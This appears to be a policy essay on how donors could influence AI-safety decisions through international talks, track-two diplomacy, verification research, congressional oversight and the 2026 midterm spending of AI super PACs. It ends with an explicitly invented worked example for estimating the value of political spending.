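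None of these accounts mentions a formal seat for companies or civil groups. Executives had informal access, on the plane to Beijing and at Trump's table during the September state dinner. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had an even more useful position, since he sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the talks, as Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. One proposal was that AI developers in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. This would have given a role to developers but not to independent evaluators.

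China holds no competitive national elections, so political spending can't reach the Chinese side through them. A 2017 law also forbids foreign nonprofits to fund political activities in China and requires them to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. A foreign donor can pay for joint research and meetings with Chinese universities, but the Chinese government can stop either at any time. US law bars foreign nationals other than permanent residents from spending on American elections.

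### Paris, Manchester, the UN and Geneva

Other governments have invited more people in, but they have less control over the leading developers.

| Initiative | Governments involved | Companies' formal role | Civil groups' formal role | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | United States, China | None reported | None reported | None announced |
| Paris Call | Nine signers by November 10 | Signed | Four signed, on one published list | None |
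| Manchester Compact | Britain, which wants the G20 to join | Consulted by the prime minister | None announced | Not settled |
| UN framework | No negotiation yet | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Members of a UN arms convention | None of their own | May attend and speak, but not vote | Not settled |

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on November 9. About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government, leaders of AI companies and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." The governments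 promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but neither the United States nor China signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the text is too weak.

The published versions of the Paris declaration differ, which suggests that officials were still changing it on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signers, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's research organization LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company and all four civil society groups. The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification"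 among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Somebody may have argued for that word at the last minute, or Canada may have posted an old draft. In either case, a small organization at the meeting had a better chance of changing the text than a large one outside it.

France had taken a different position seven weeks earlier. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders of more than 20 countries called on September 21 for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, and that France did not sign. Governments may well prefer declarations they host themselves, so for a donor, helping the next host prepare a text is more promising than pressing reluctant states to join another government's.

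Britain is next to take over the G20 presidency, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 members to agree on a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check on developers, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Two days before the announcement, Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. The announcement mentions no similar calls to civil groups, but past G20 presidencies have run side groups for business, think tanks and civil society, and Britain could do the same.

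Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, British legislation may stall too. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as further obstacles. The United States had used its own G20 presidency for the opposite purpose, urging members in September to avoid rules made specially for AI. Chen reports that China signed the resulting Carolina Principles.

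Outside groups may find it easier to help British officials than to lobby them. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Outside evaluators could test those proposals and publish their findings within weeks. Most foreign donors cannot legally give to British political parties, but they can pay for this work.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI framework with independent oversight to be agreed within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't make governments negotiate, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor will decide how hard to press. Accredited nonprofits can attend many UN meetings, but there is no draft yet for them to influence.

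Governments agreed in Geneva on November 21 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding. Campaigners have attended these talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from the start. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so years of advocacy can fail if one military power objects.

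### Scientists who worked across borders

Nuclear arms control offers the best historical evidence on whether outsiders can influence rival powers. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how Western scientists and doctors worked with Soviet colleagues on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces.

Private money paid for some of this work. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton financed the first Pugwash conference, which brought 22 scientists to a village in Nova Scotia in July 1957. Scientists in the Pugwash network later proposed using sealed automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in late 1962. The Soviet and American governments still could not agree on inspections, so their 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but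 not underground.

An agreement on missile defense took a little longer. In about 1964, American scientists began telling Soviet colleagues that defenses against missiles would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first found the argument absurd, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defenses.

Evangelista's explanation is based on how the Soviet state worked. Foreigners could reach very few people, but policy could change quickly once one of those people had persuaded the leader. As the system opened up in the late 1980s, access became easier for foreign scientists, but also for Soviet opponents of disarmament. The explanation suggests a handful of trusted Chinese researchers may matter more than any broad campaign in China. It also implies long periods in which nothing works, because an uninterested leader can ignore all of those researchers.

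The scientists were not the only influence. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments in 1962, and fallout worried the public. Evangelista argues for the scientists' influence mainly by showing that particular ideas from their meetings reached Soviet leaders. This is better evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the meetings.

One episode moved much faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear tests. By July, American scientists were installing seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site. They could start that quickly because they already knew the right Soviet academicians and because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the project to succeed. This showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory, which many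 American officials had doubted. The Reagan administration kept testing anyway, and American tests stopped only in 1992, when Congress passed a moratorium.

### Protest and the decision to negotiate

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf finds that protest often made US presidents more willing to negotiate. Protesters could do this by making a president fear losing votes, helping members of Congress build coalitions, or supplying arguments to officials who already favored talks.

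The nuclear freeze campaign is the clearest example. In its founding appeal, drafted in 1980, the researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and talks on strategic arms opened in Geneva the same month. But European allies also wanted talks, and Reagan had always said he would negotiate after rearming. In his opening proposals, he demanded far more than the Soviet side was likely to accept. Protest probably brought the talks forward, but it did not produce an agreement.

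| Effort | Main route | Began | First result | Treaty | Years to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the test ban | Scientists to Soviet leader | 1957 | Khrushchev accepts automatic detectors, 1962 | 1963 | 6 |
| Scientists against missile defense | Scientists to Soviet advisers | About 1964 | Talks open, 1969 | 1972 | 8 |
| Protest against nuclear tests | Public opinion to White House | 1954 | Talks open, 1958 | 1963 | 9 |
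| Nuclear freeze | Voters and Congress to White House | 1980 | Talks open, 1982 | 1991 | 11 |

Fast AI progress would not allow that much time. If the best models' time horizon kept doubling at the latest rate estimated by METR, it would double 20 times in the six years of the quickest case. Nobody can say what an agreement drafted at the start of such a period should contain.

But getting governments to talk may not take as long this time. In 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, without any mass protest. A frightening product led to talks within weeks, whereas protest had taken two to four years. According to Chen, Chinese officials had repeatedly told their counterparts how important the talks were. Donors therefore don't need to fund a movement to get the two governments to talk. The negotiations still need specific promises that both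 governments could accept and check, and an American president who wants them.

### What money can support

One way to develop such promises is track-two diplomacy, in which experts or former officials talk without formally representing their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. Participants can test an idea without committing anyone to it, and a government can deny involvement. Both sides discussed AI safeguards at a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August 2026, a few weeks before the official talks.

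Mundie's role is the best recent evidence that these contacts reach governments, though he also had a long career at Microsoft, which has unusually close ties to Beijing. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that the wider political relationship is a constant obstacle. Xiao, writing from the Tsinghua side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), finds it remarkable that official AI talks nevertheless lapsed for more than two years. The unofficial meetings could not prevent that gap, but because of them, some people already knew one another when the governments wanted to talk again.

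A donor can pay for staff, interpreters, travel and research between meetings. Steady funding is more useful than large sums, because participants need years to earn trust. A dialogue started now would probably help little before 2028, so a donor who expects fast progress would do better to support an existing one. Participants also need legal advice, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized Americans from dealing with a foreign government to influence its disputes with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, but an administration that dislikes a dialogue could still threaten participants with prosecution.

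The case for funding research on verification is stronger, because an agreement to limit AI development does little if either side can cheat undetected. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method. Specialized chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

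Inspectors need not examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a secret run used 2 percent of the chips, inspectors who sampled 100 chips would catch it about 87 percent of the time. If better algorithms let the cheater use only 0.5 percent, the chance would fall to 39 percent, and inspectors would need to sample about 400 chips to restore it. The method also fails if the cheater can tamper with the snapshots or hide chips from the sample. Engineers can work on these problems without access to the negotiations, and both governments could use the results at short notice, as they did with work on detecting nuclear tests. The incident channel needs simpler tools that researchers could draft in months, such as a shared scale for how serious an incident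 is.

Public campaigns have a narrower use. Trump already talks to Xi about AI but opposes global rules, and a campaign would have to make that position politically damaging for him. Knopf's evidence suggests a campaign can do this through Congress as well as through voters. A US campaign would take at least a year or two and would put no comparable pressure on Beijing. A campaign is more likely to work in Britain or France, whose leaders have already asked for agreements and would have to explain a failure.

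Open letters are quicker. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak out, but developers also disclosed alarming incidents that summer, which would have given executives a reason to do so even without the letter.

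Most of the letter's force came from its signers, whose employers can't easily replace them. A donor could not have bought that force, and evidence of payment would have ruined it. Donors can pay for legal advice to employees who fear retaliation, and for the engineering the signers asked for. Without it, a president who accepted their request could not tell whether China was slowing down too.

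## How elections and Congress affect executive decisions

The moratorium that ended American nuclear tests in 1992 was part of a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium, but the bill also funded a particle collider in Texas, and he signed it a month before an election. Campaigners who had failed to persuade two presidents won the moratorium from Congress.

That case is the best evidence that election money can affect decisions made in the White House, the Commerce Department or the NSA. Without reaching the official who decides, donors can help elect the members of Congress who confirm that official, fund the official's program and demand an explanation under oath.

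### Seven levers

The numbers in the table assume that every member votes.

| Lever | Legislators needed | Time | Can a veto stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the president | None, unless no candidate wins 270 electoral votes | Next election in November 2028 | No |
| Confirming officials | 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president | Weeks to months | No |
| Appropriations | 218 representatives and 60 senators to pass a bill; a House majority or 41 senators to block one | Every year | Yes, but the agencies then risk running out of money |
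| Annual defense bill | Same as for appropriations | About a year | Yes, though Congress overrode the last veto |
| Hearings and subpoenas | One committee's majority, or in the House often its chair alone | Weeks to begin, up to years to enforce | No |
| Rewriting a statute | 218 and 60 with the president's consent; 290 and 67 without it | Months to years | Yes |
| Threatening any of these | None | Immediate | Only if the president expects a veto to hold |

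A presidential election is the most powerful way to influence these decisions, because the president controls six of the seven channels, but the next president doesn't take office until January 20, 2029. At METR's latest rate, the best models' time horizon would double about seven more times before then. Donors can have some effect earlier, because candidates will start taking positions on AI in 2027, when they badly need money and attention.

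The Senate confirms the secretaries of commerce, defense and the treasury, the under secretary who runs export controls, and the director of the NSA. Senators can demand a promise in exchange for their votes, for instance that a new NSA director will show the intelligence committees the test criteria for covered frontier models. But they can do this only when a post falls vacant, and even then an acting official can usually fill it for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. White House advisers don't need confirmation, so senators never had a vote on David Sacks.

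Agencies may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and one sentence in a spending bill can forbid them to spend any on a named activity. A president who wants to block that sentence has to veto the whole bill. The Trump administration has withheld money that Congress told it to spend, so a ban on spending is firmer than an order to spend. Bans work best against expensive programs. An export-control letter costs the Commerce Department almost nothing to write, so cutting a budget would hardly prevent one.

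Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year since 1961, so legislators who want to set rules on how the military buys and uses AI know that a suitable bill is coming. The committees write it in spring and early summer, and the president usually signs it in December. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. White House opposition can still get a clause dropped before the final vote, as happened with a chip provision in 2025.

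Hearings are the first tool a new majority can use. In *A Roadmap for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, Lasher explains that House rules let a committee issue subpoenas by majority vote or at the chair's discretion, and that the majority has near-total control over investigative hearings. In a campaign paper, Lasher (2026) counts 63 hearings House Republicans held to attack Biden's policies between 2023 and 2025, and more than 91 subpoenas from the Judiciary Committee alone. Minority members can mostly write letters and publicize what they learn, although in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, Rapallo (2026) thinks scholars have overlooked many of their tools.

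House subpoenas are hard to enforce. If an official ignores one, the House can sue or refer the matter to the Justice Department, which works for the president. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so an official subpoenaed in 2027 who could delay that long would outlast the next Congress. AI companies are easier to pressure because they have investors and reputations to protect, but Trump's November order limits what those with federal contracts may tell Congress.

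Rewriting a statute is the hardest way for Congress to constrain an unwilling president. Congress could narrow the export-control law or define what counts as a covered frontier model, but Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Letting a power expire is easier because the president has no bill to veto. Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and a House majority or 41 senators can block the renewal.

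Threats require no spending and can work immediately if officials believe them. The House's January 2026 vote on remote access may have prompted the Commerce Department's November chip rule, or officials may have planned the rule anyway.

### What investigations do to a president

Brookings (2021) cites research showing that from 1898 to 2014, House committees investigated the executive more aggressively when the president belonged to the other party. The same will probably happen from January 2027. The best evidence on whether it will hurt the president comes from Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*.

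Kriner and Schickler identified 3,507 congressional hearings between 1953 and 2006 into alleged misconduct in the executive branch, and compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating. Unpopular presidents attract investigations, so a simple correlation would not show whether hearings lower approval or low approval leads to hearings. To address this, they used only the variation in hearings that came from how many days Congress was in session, which they thought had no effect of its own on a president's popularity.

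Each extra day of congressional hearings investigating the president lowered presidential approval by about 0.13 percentage points. Going from no hearing days in a month to 20 lowered it by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as a large fall in consumer confidence. Twenty days is well above the monthly average of just over nine and the median of five, according to a summary on the LSE USAPP blog, *Sustained congressional investigations into the president can seriously erode their popular support* (2014).

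The losses add up, because in the model 86 percent of one month's loss carries over into the next. If committees held 20 extra days of hearings every month for six months, the total loss would be

2.6 × (1 − 0.86<sup>6</sup>) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 11 points

Kriner and Schickler do not make this calculation, and it assumes that voters never tire of the subject. The method may also exaggerate the effect of hearings. When Congress is in session, its members criticize the president in many other ways, which could account for some of the damage.

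A survey experiment addresses part of that doubt. In April 2011, Kriner and Schickler gave 1,167 adults on an online work platform a mock news story about new greenhouse gas rules. Some versions added an accusation that the Obama administration had abused its powers.

| Who made the accusation | Change in Obama's approval |
|---|---|
| A Senate committee run by Democrats | −8 points |
| A House committee run by Republicans | −5.5 points |
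| "Some political observers" | −1 point |

In the control group, 48 percent approved of Obama. Only the first result was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though the second narrowly missed. Democrats in the sample did not respond to the Republican committee. Republican voters may likewise ignore what Democratic committees find about Trump's AI policy, while independents may listen. The sample was young, with a median age of 28, and answered right after reading one story.

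The content of a hearing also mattered. Kriner and Schickler found another 9,761 hearings in which committees oversaw the executive without alleging misconduct, and these had no effect on the president's approval. A hearing on how the government should test AI models would probably fall into that group, but one on whether officials used the June export-control letter to punish Anthropic would not, because it would involve an allegation of misconduct. Safety donors who pay for expert witnesses mostly have hearings on topics like testing in mind, which can inform legislators but won't threaten a president's approval.

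A lower approval rating matters here only if it also changes a decision. A later book by Kriner and Schickler, also called *Investigating the President*, covers nearly 13,000 days of hearings since 1898 and argues that investigations do affect policy. They also point out that a president who expects an investigation may change course in advance, so there would be no hearing to count. Trump can't run for president again, so he may care less about his own rating than about how his party will do in 2028.

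### What AI money did in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among the largest donors.

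Public First is a network that wants stronger AI safeguards. Its central nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million within ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic gave $20 million of that total on condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The network's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, while Leading the Future's main fund still had $31.5 million after passing $20 million to its affiliates, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

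Both networks have hidden some of their money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First's nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group calls a breach of disclosure rules.

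AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million of it in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, lost in June to Micah Lasher. Stan's figures for the race are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support.

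The result was a limited win for Leading the Future. The network kept Bores, a hostile legislator, out of Congress, which may serve as a warning to others. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and published the plans for subpoenas and hearings described above. Bores told reporters that the spending had mainly made AI a bigger issue.

Both networks then limited their general-election spending. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Most of the AI money in close races supported candidates who lost, as this selection from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, shows.

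| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's side | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same group | Lost |
| Alabama's 2nd House district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Won the primary, lost in November |
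| North Carolina's 1st House district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a pro-regulation group | Lost in November |
| Colorado's 8th House district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending at $4.8 million, and the money may have hurt Graham. The winner, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) notes that Graham had taken more money from AI boosters than any other candidate.

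### Two readings of the results

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Two facts support that reading. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters on Newsweek's scorecard. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. In October, even Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

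Leading the Future had a different aim, which its spokesman described in July as building a "deep bench" of friendly legislators. By that standard, a donation to a safe incumbent is well spent if the incumbent remembers it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's goals as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. Bores's defeat served the second goal regardless of who replaced him.

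Neither reading explains the losses as well as the national swing does. Yglesias (2026) observes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that Democrats had a very strong year and that the country voted more than four points further toward them than polls had suggested. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including Public First's. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that wealthy spenders with no particular interest in AI policy also lost. Newsweek's 13 out of 15 would be evidence against AI boosters only if boosters made up a clearly smaller share of the Republicans who survived similar races.

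Win rates are no better evidence, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. A spokesman claimed that Fairshake had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

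A group that picked candidates at random in the 18 competitive races would win nine on average. With the 74 safe races, it would have 83 wins in 92, or 90 percent. Donors judging a super PAC should ask for its record in competitive races, weighted by dollars, and compare it with how the candidates' party did in similar races where the group spent nothing.

### What campaign money buys

Gifts to a safe incumbent may affect whom the incumbent listens to, even though they can't change who wins. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a real lobbying campaign. In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House members of one party to meet about a dozen local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in emails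 to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in emails to the other 127.

| Most senior person the group met | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the supporters donors in the emails had little effect on whether they got a meeting, but a large effect on how senior a person they met. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so shared opinions can't explain the difference, although they could in most studies of money and access. The difference appeared even though the emails did not say that the supporters had given to the member of Congress in question.

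The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight of 64 offices offered donors access to a member or chief of staff, and three of 127 offered constituents the same. Better access also produced no visible result. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from both groups, and it never came to a vote.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested city governments in five states with public records requests and found no sign that donors got better treatment. Cities are legally required to answer such requests, while a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason. Money may matter more where officials have that choice, as they do in most of the executive channels, but nobody has run such an experiment on the White House or the Commerce Department.

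Campaign money seems to buy fewer votes than candidates think. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Campaigns mailed, phoned or visited randomly chosen voters, and researchers measured how people voted or meant to vote. The average effect in general elections was about zero. Early contact sometimes changed opinions, but the change had faded by election day.

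They have less evidence on television, where super PACs spend heavily. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared neighboring counties in different television markets and found that airing more ads than an opponent did win candidates some votes, with larger effects in races for lower offices than for president.

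Kalla and Broockman also found exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, and in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. The attack on "Data Center Darline" resembles the second exception, since seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community.

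The first exception fits the advice in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, which appeared before the campaign. The essay argued that money has more effect in primaries than in general elections, and that the first dollars spent in a race matter more than later ones. By that reasoning, Public First should have spent well under $15 million supporting Bores. But the essay's main argument was that the threat of opposition spending by either side gives legislators a reason to follow voters, who want more regulation. If so, Public First's money could affect votes in Congress even where its candidates lost. The first votes of 2027 will be an early test of this.

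### Whether any of this reached the executive

No account of the 2026 campaign connects the spending to an executive decision on AI. Leading the Future was mostly trying to influence legislation. Its largest effort was in a New York congressional primary in June. Trump signed Order 14409 and the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that same month, but reporters have traced both decisions to cyber risks and personal contacts.

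The election may already have had an effect that a safety donor would not want. Trump issued his order on contractors' dealings with Congress 17 days after Democrats won control of the committees. The order could be a response to the election, or his lawyers could have been preparing it for months.

AI money probably did not decide who controls Congress. Democrats could end up with as many as 56 senators, so no single race settled the Senate majority. The committees would therefore have gained their new powers without any AI spending, and the cheaper opportunity for a donor is to help them use those powers well. They will need staff who understand model evaluations, witnesses without ties to the developers, and questions precise enough that an official can't evade them. Charities can lawfully pay for much of the research this requires.

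Congress could influence executive decisions in several ways before 2029. Committees can hold hearings within weeks of the new Congress starting on January 3, 2027, and the Senate can bargain over the next nominee to run the NSA or the export-control bureau. The new Congress's first defense bill should be ready in December 2027. Technical limits would quickly become outdated, so legislators would do better to use the bill to require disclosure, such as publication of the early-access framework. A statute that Trump opposes has little chance of becoming law in 2027 or 2028.

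Unlike midterm spending, presidential spending can help choose the person who makes executive decisions, but it costs far more, and the winner takes office only in 2029. By then, fast AI progress may have settled the questions a safety donor cares about most. The persuasion studies suggest that advertisements in October 2028 would change few votes. Money would probably do more in the primaries, which begin early in 2028, and in the months before them, when a donor can offer a candidate both funds and a worked-out policy. Sacks's access to Trump, for example, began with a fundraiser months before an election.

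Advertising can also target the president directly. An advocacy group can buy time on the news programs he watches, in Washington or wherever he spends his weekends, for much less than a national campaign would cost. In October 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario ran a television campaign in the United States that used Ronald Reagan's words to criticize tariffs, and Trump noticed it and broke off trade talks with Canada.

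Praise carries less risk of that kind. Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser, leads Innovation Council Action, which exists to support the administration's AI policy. Safety donors could take the same approach with ads that credit Trump for the testing he has already ordered and ask for a little more. They would have to accept that the ads might help him politically, and that he could take the credit and change nothing.

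## Estimating what a political dollar buys when progress is fast

A donor choosing among a testing laboratory, a congressional primary and television ads aimed at Trump has to estimate each option's reach, which is the change in the probability of a preferred decision. The donor also has to estimate how many of the important decisions the money could affect and how much those decisions matter.

### The method

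Call a government choice about AI decisive if it substantially changes the risk. Let *V* be the stakes, meaning what it is worth to the donor for all the decisive choices to go the preferred way instead of none of them. For each channel *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the share of decisive choices that officials make there, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the reach of $10 million. Then

value = *V* × Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>i</sub>*

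The sum is the change in the probability that a decisive choice picked at random turns out as the donor wants. It applies to a donor who spends $10 million in every channel, or $50 million across five channels. If some choices matter much more than others, the donor should weight the shares by importance.

To estimate the shares, a donor can list the ten or so decisions that seem likely to matter over the next few years, such as who may block a model's release, and give each a probability of being made in each channel. To estimate reach, the donor should start with how often similar efforts have worked, then adjust for personal contacts. The donor needs two sets of shares, one for slow progress and one for fast.

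### A worked example

Every share and reach in this example is invented. "Defense and classified" includes national security memoranda and defense contracts.

| Channel | Share, slow | Share, fast | Reach per $10 million | Share × reach, slow | Share × reach, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.0120 | 0.0030 |
| Executive order | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
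| Export control | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Defense and classified | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Diplomacy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.0152 | 0.0087 |

The money buys about 1.5 percentage points if progress is slow and 0.9 if it is fast. Political spending is therefore worth more under fast progress only if the stakes are more than about 1.75 times as high as under slow progress (0.0152 / 0.0087).

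Many safety donors would say the stakes are high enough to meet the threshold for spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual argument that preparing too little for fast progress is worse than preparing too much. If advanced AI arrives late, the early money has still paid for testing facilities and trained people. But the paper also warns that the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. A donor should therefore write down a figure for the stakes before looking at the threshold.

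The program is worth funding if *V* exceeds $50 million divided by the total. That threshold is about $3.3 billion in the slow world and $5.7 billion in the fast one. Anyone who thinks AI might kill millions of people will put *V* far above both. Technical research would pass the same test, so the donor still has to compare it with the program.

A donor with only $10 million would normally put it all in the best channel. In the slow world that is statute, worth 0.012. In the fast world statute and executive orders tie at 0.003, and the threshold rises to 4. A donor who can influence only executive orders gets 0.002 in the slow world and 0.003 in the fast one, so that donor's money is worth more under fast progress even if the stakes are the same.

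### Which inputs matter most

Most safety donors have no way to reach a president before a signing. Setting their reach into executive orders to zero cuts the total by 13 percent in the slow world, to 0.0132, and by 34 percent in the fast one, to 0.0057. It also raises the threshold to 2.3.

Money spent on Congress can make up for some of that. Suppose the $10 million in the statute row also changes executive orders, export controls and defense decisions, through hearings, funding limits and clauses in the defense bill, with a reach of 0.005 in each. The totals become 0.0150 and 0.0092, and the threshold falls to 1.6, slightly below where it started. If the indirect reach is only 0.001, the threshold is 2.1. The evidence for a figure as high as 0.005 is weak. Congress ended American nuclear testing through a spending bill, and Kriner and Schickler found that investigations lower a president's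 approval, but nobody has connected 2026 election spending to an executive decision on AI.

The next table starts again from the original numbers and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Reach into statutes | 1.28 | 2.32 |
| Reach into executive orders | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Reach into export controls | 1.91 | 1.51 |
| Reach into defense and classified decisions | 1.78 | 1.68 |
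| Reach into diplomacy | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Statute's share in the fast world | 1.97 | 1.42 |
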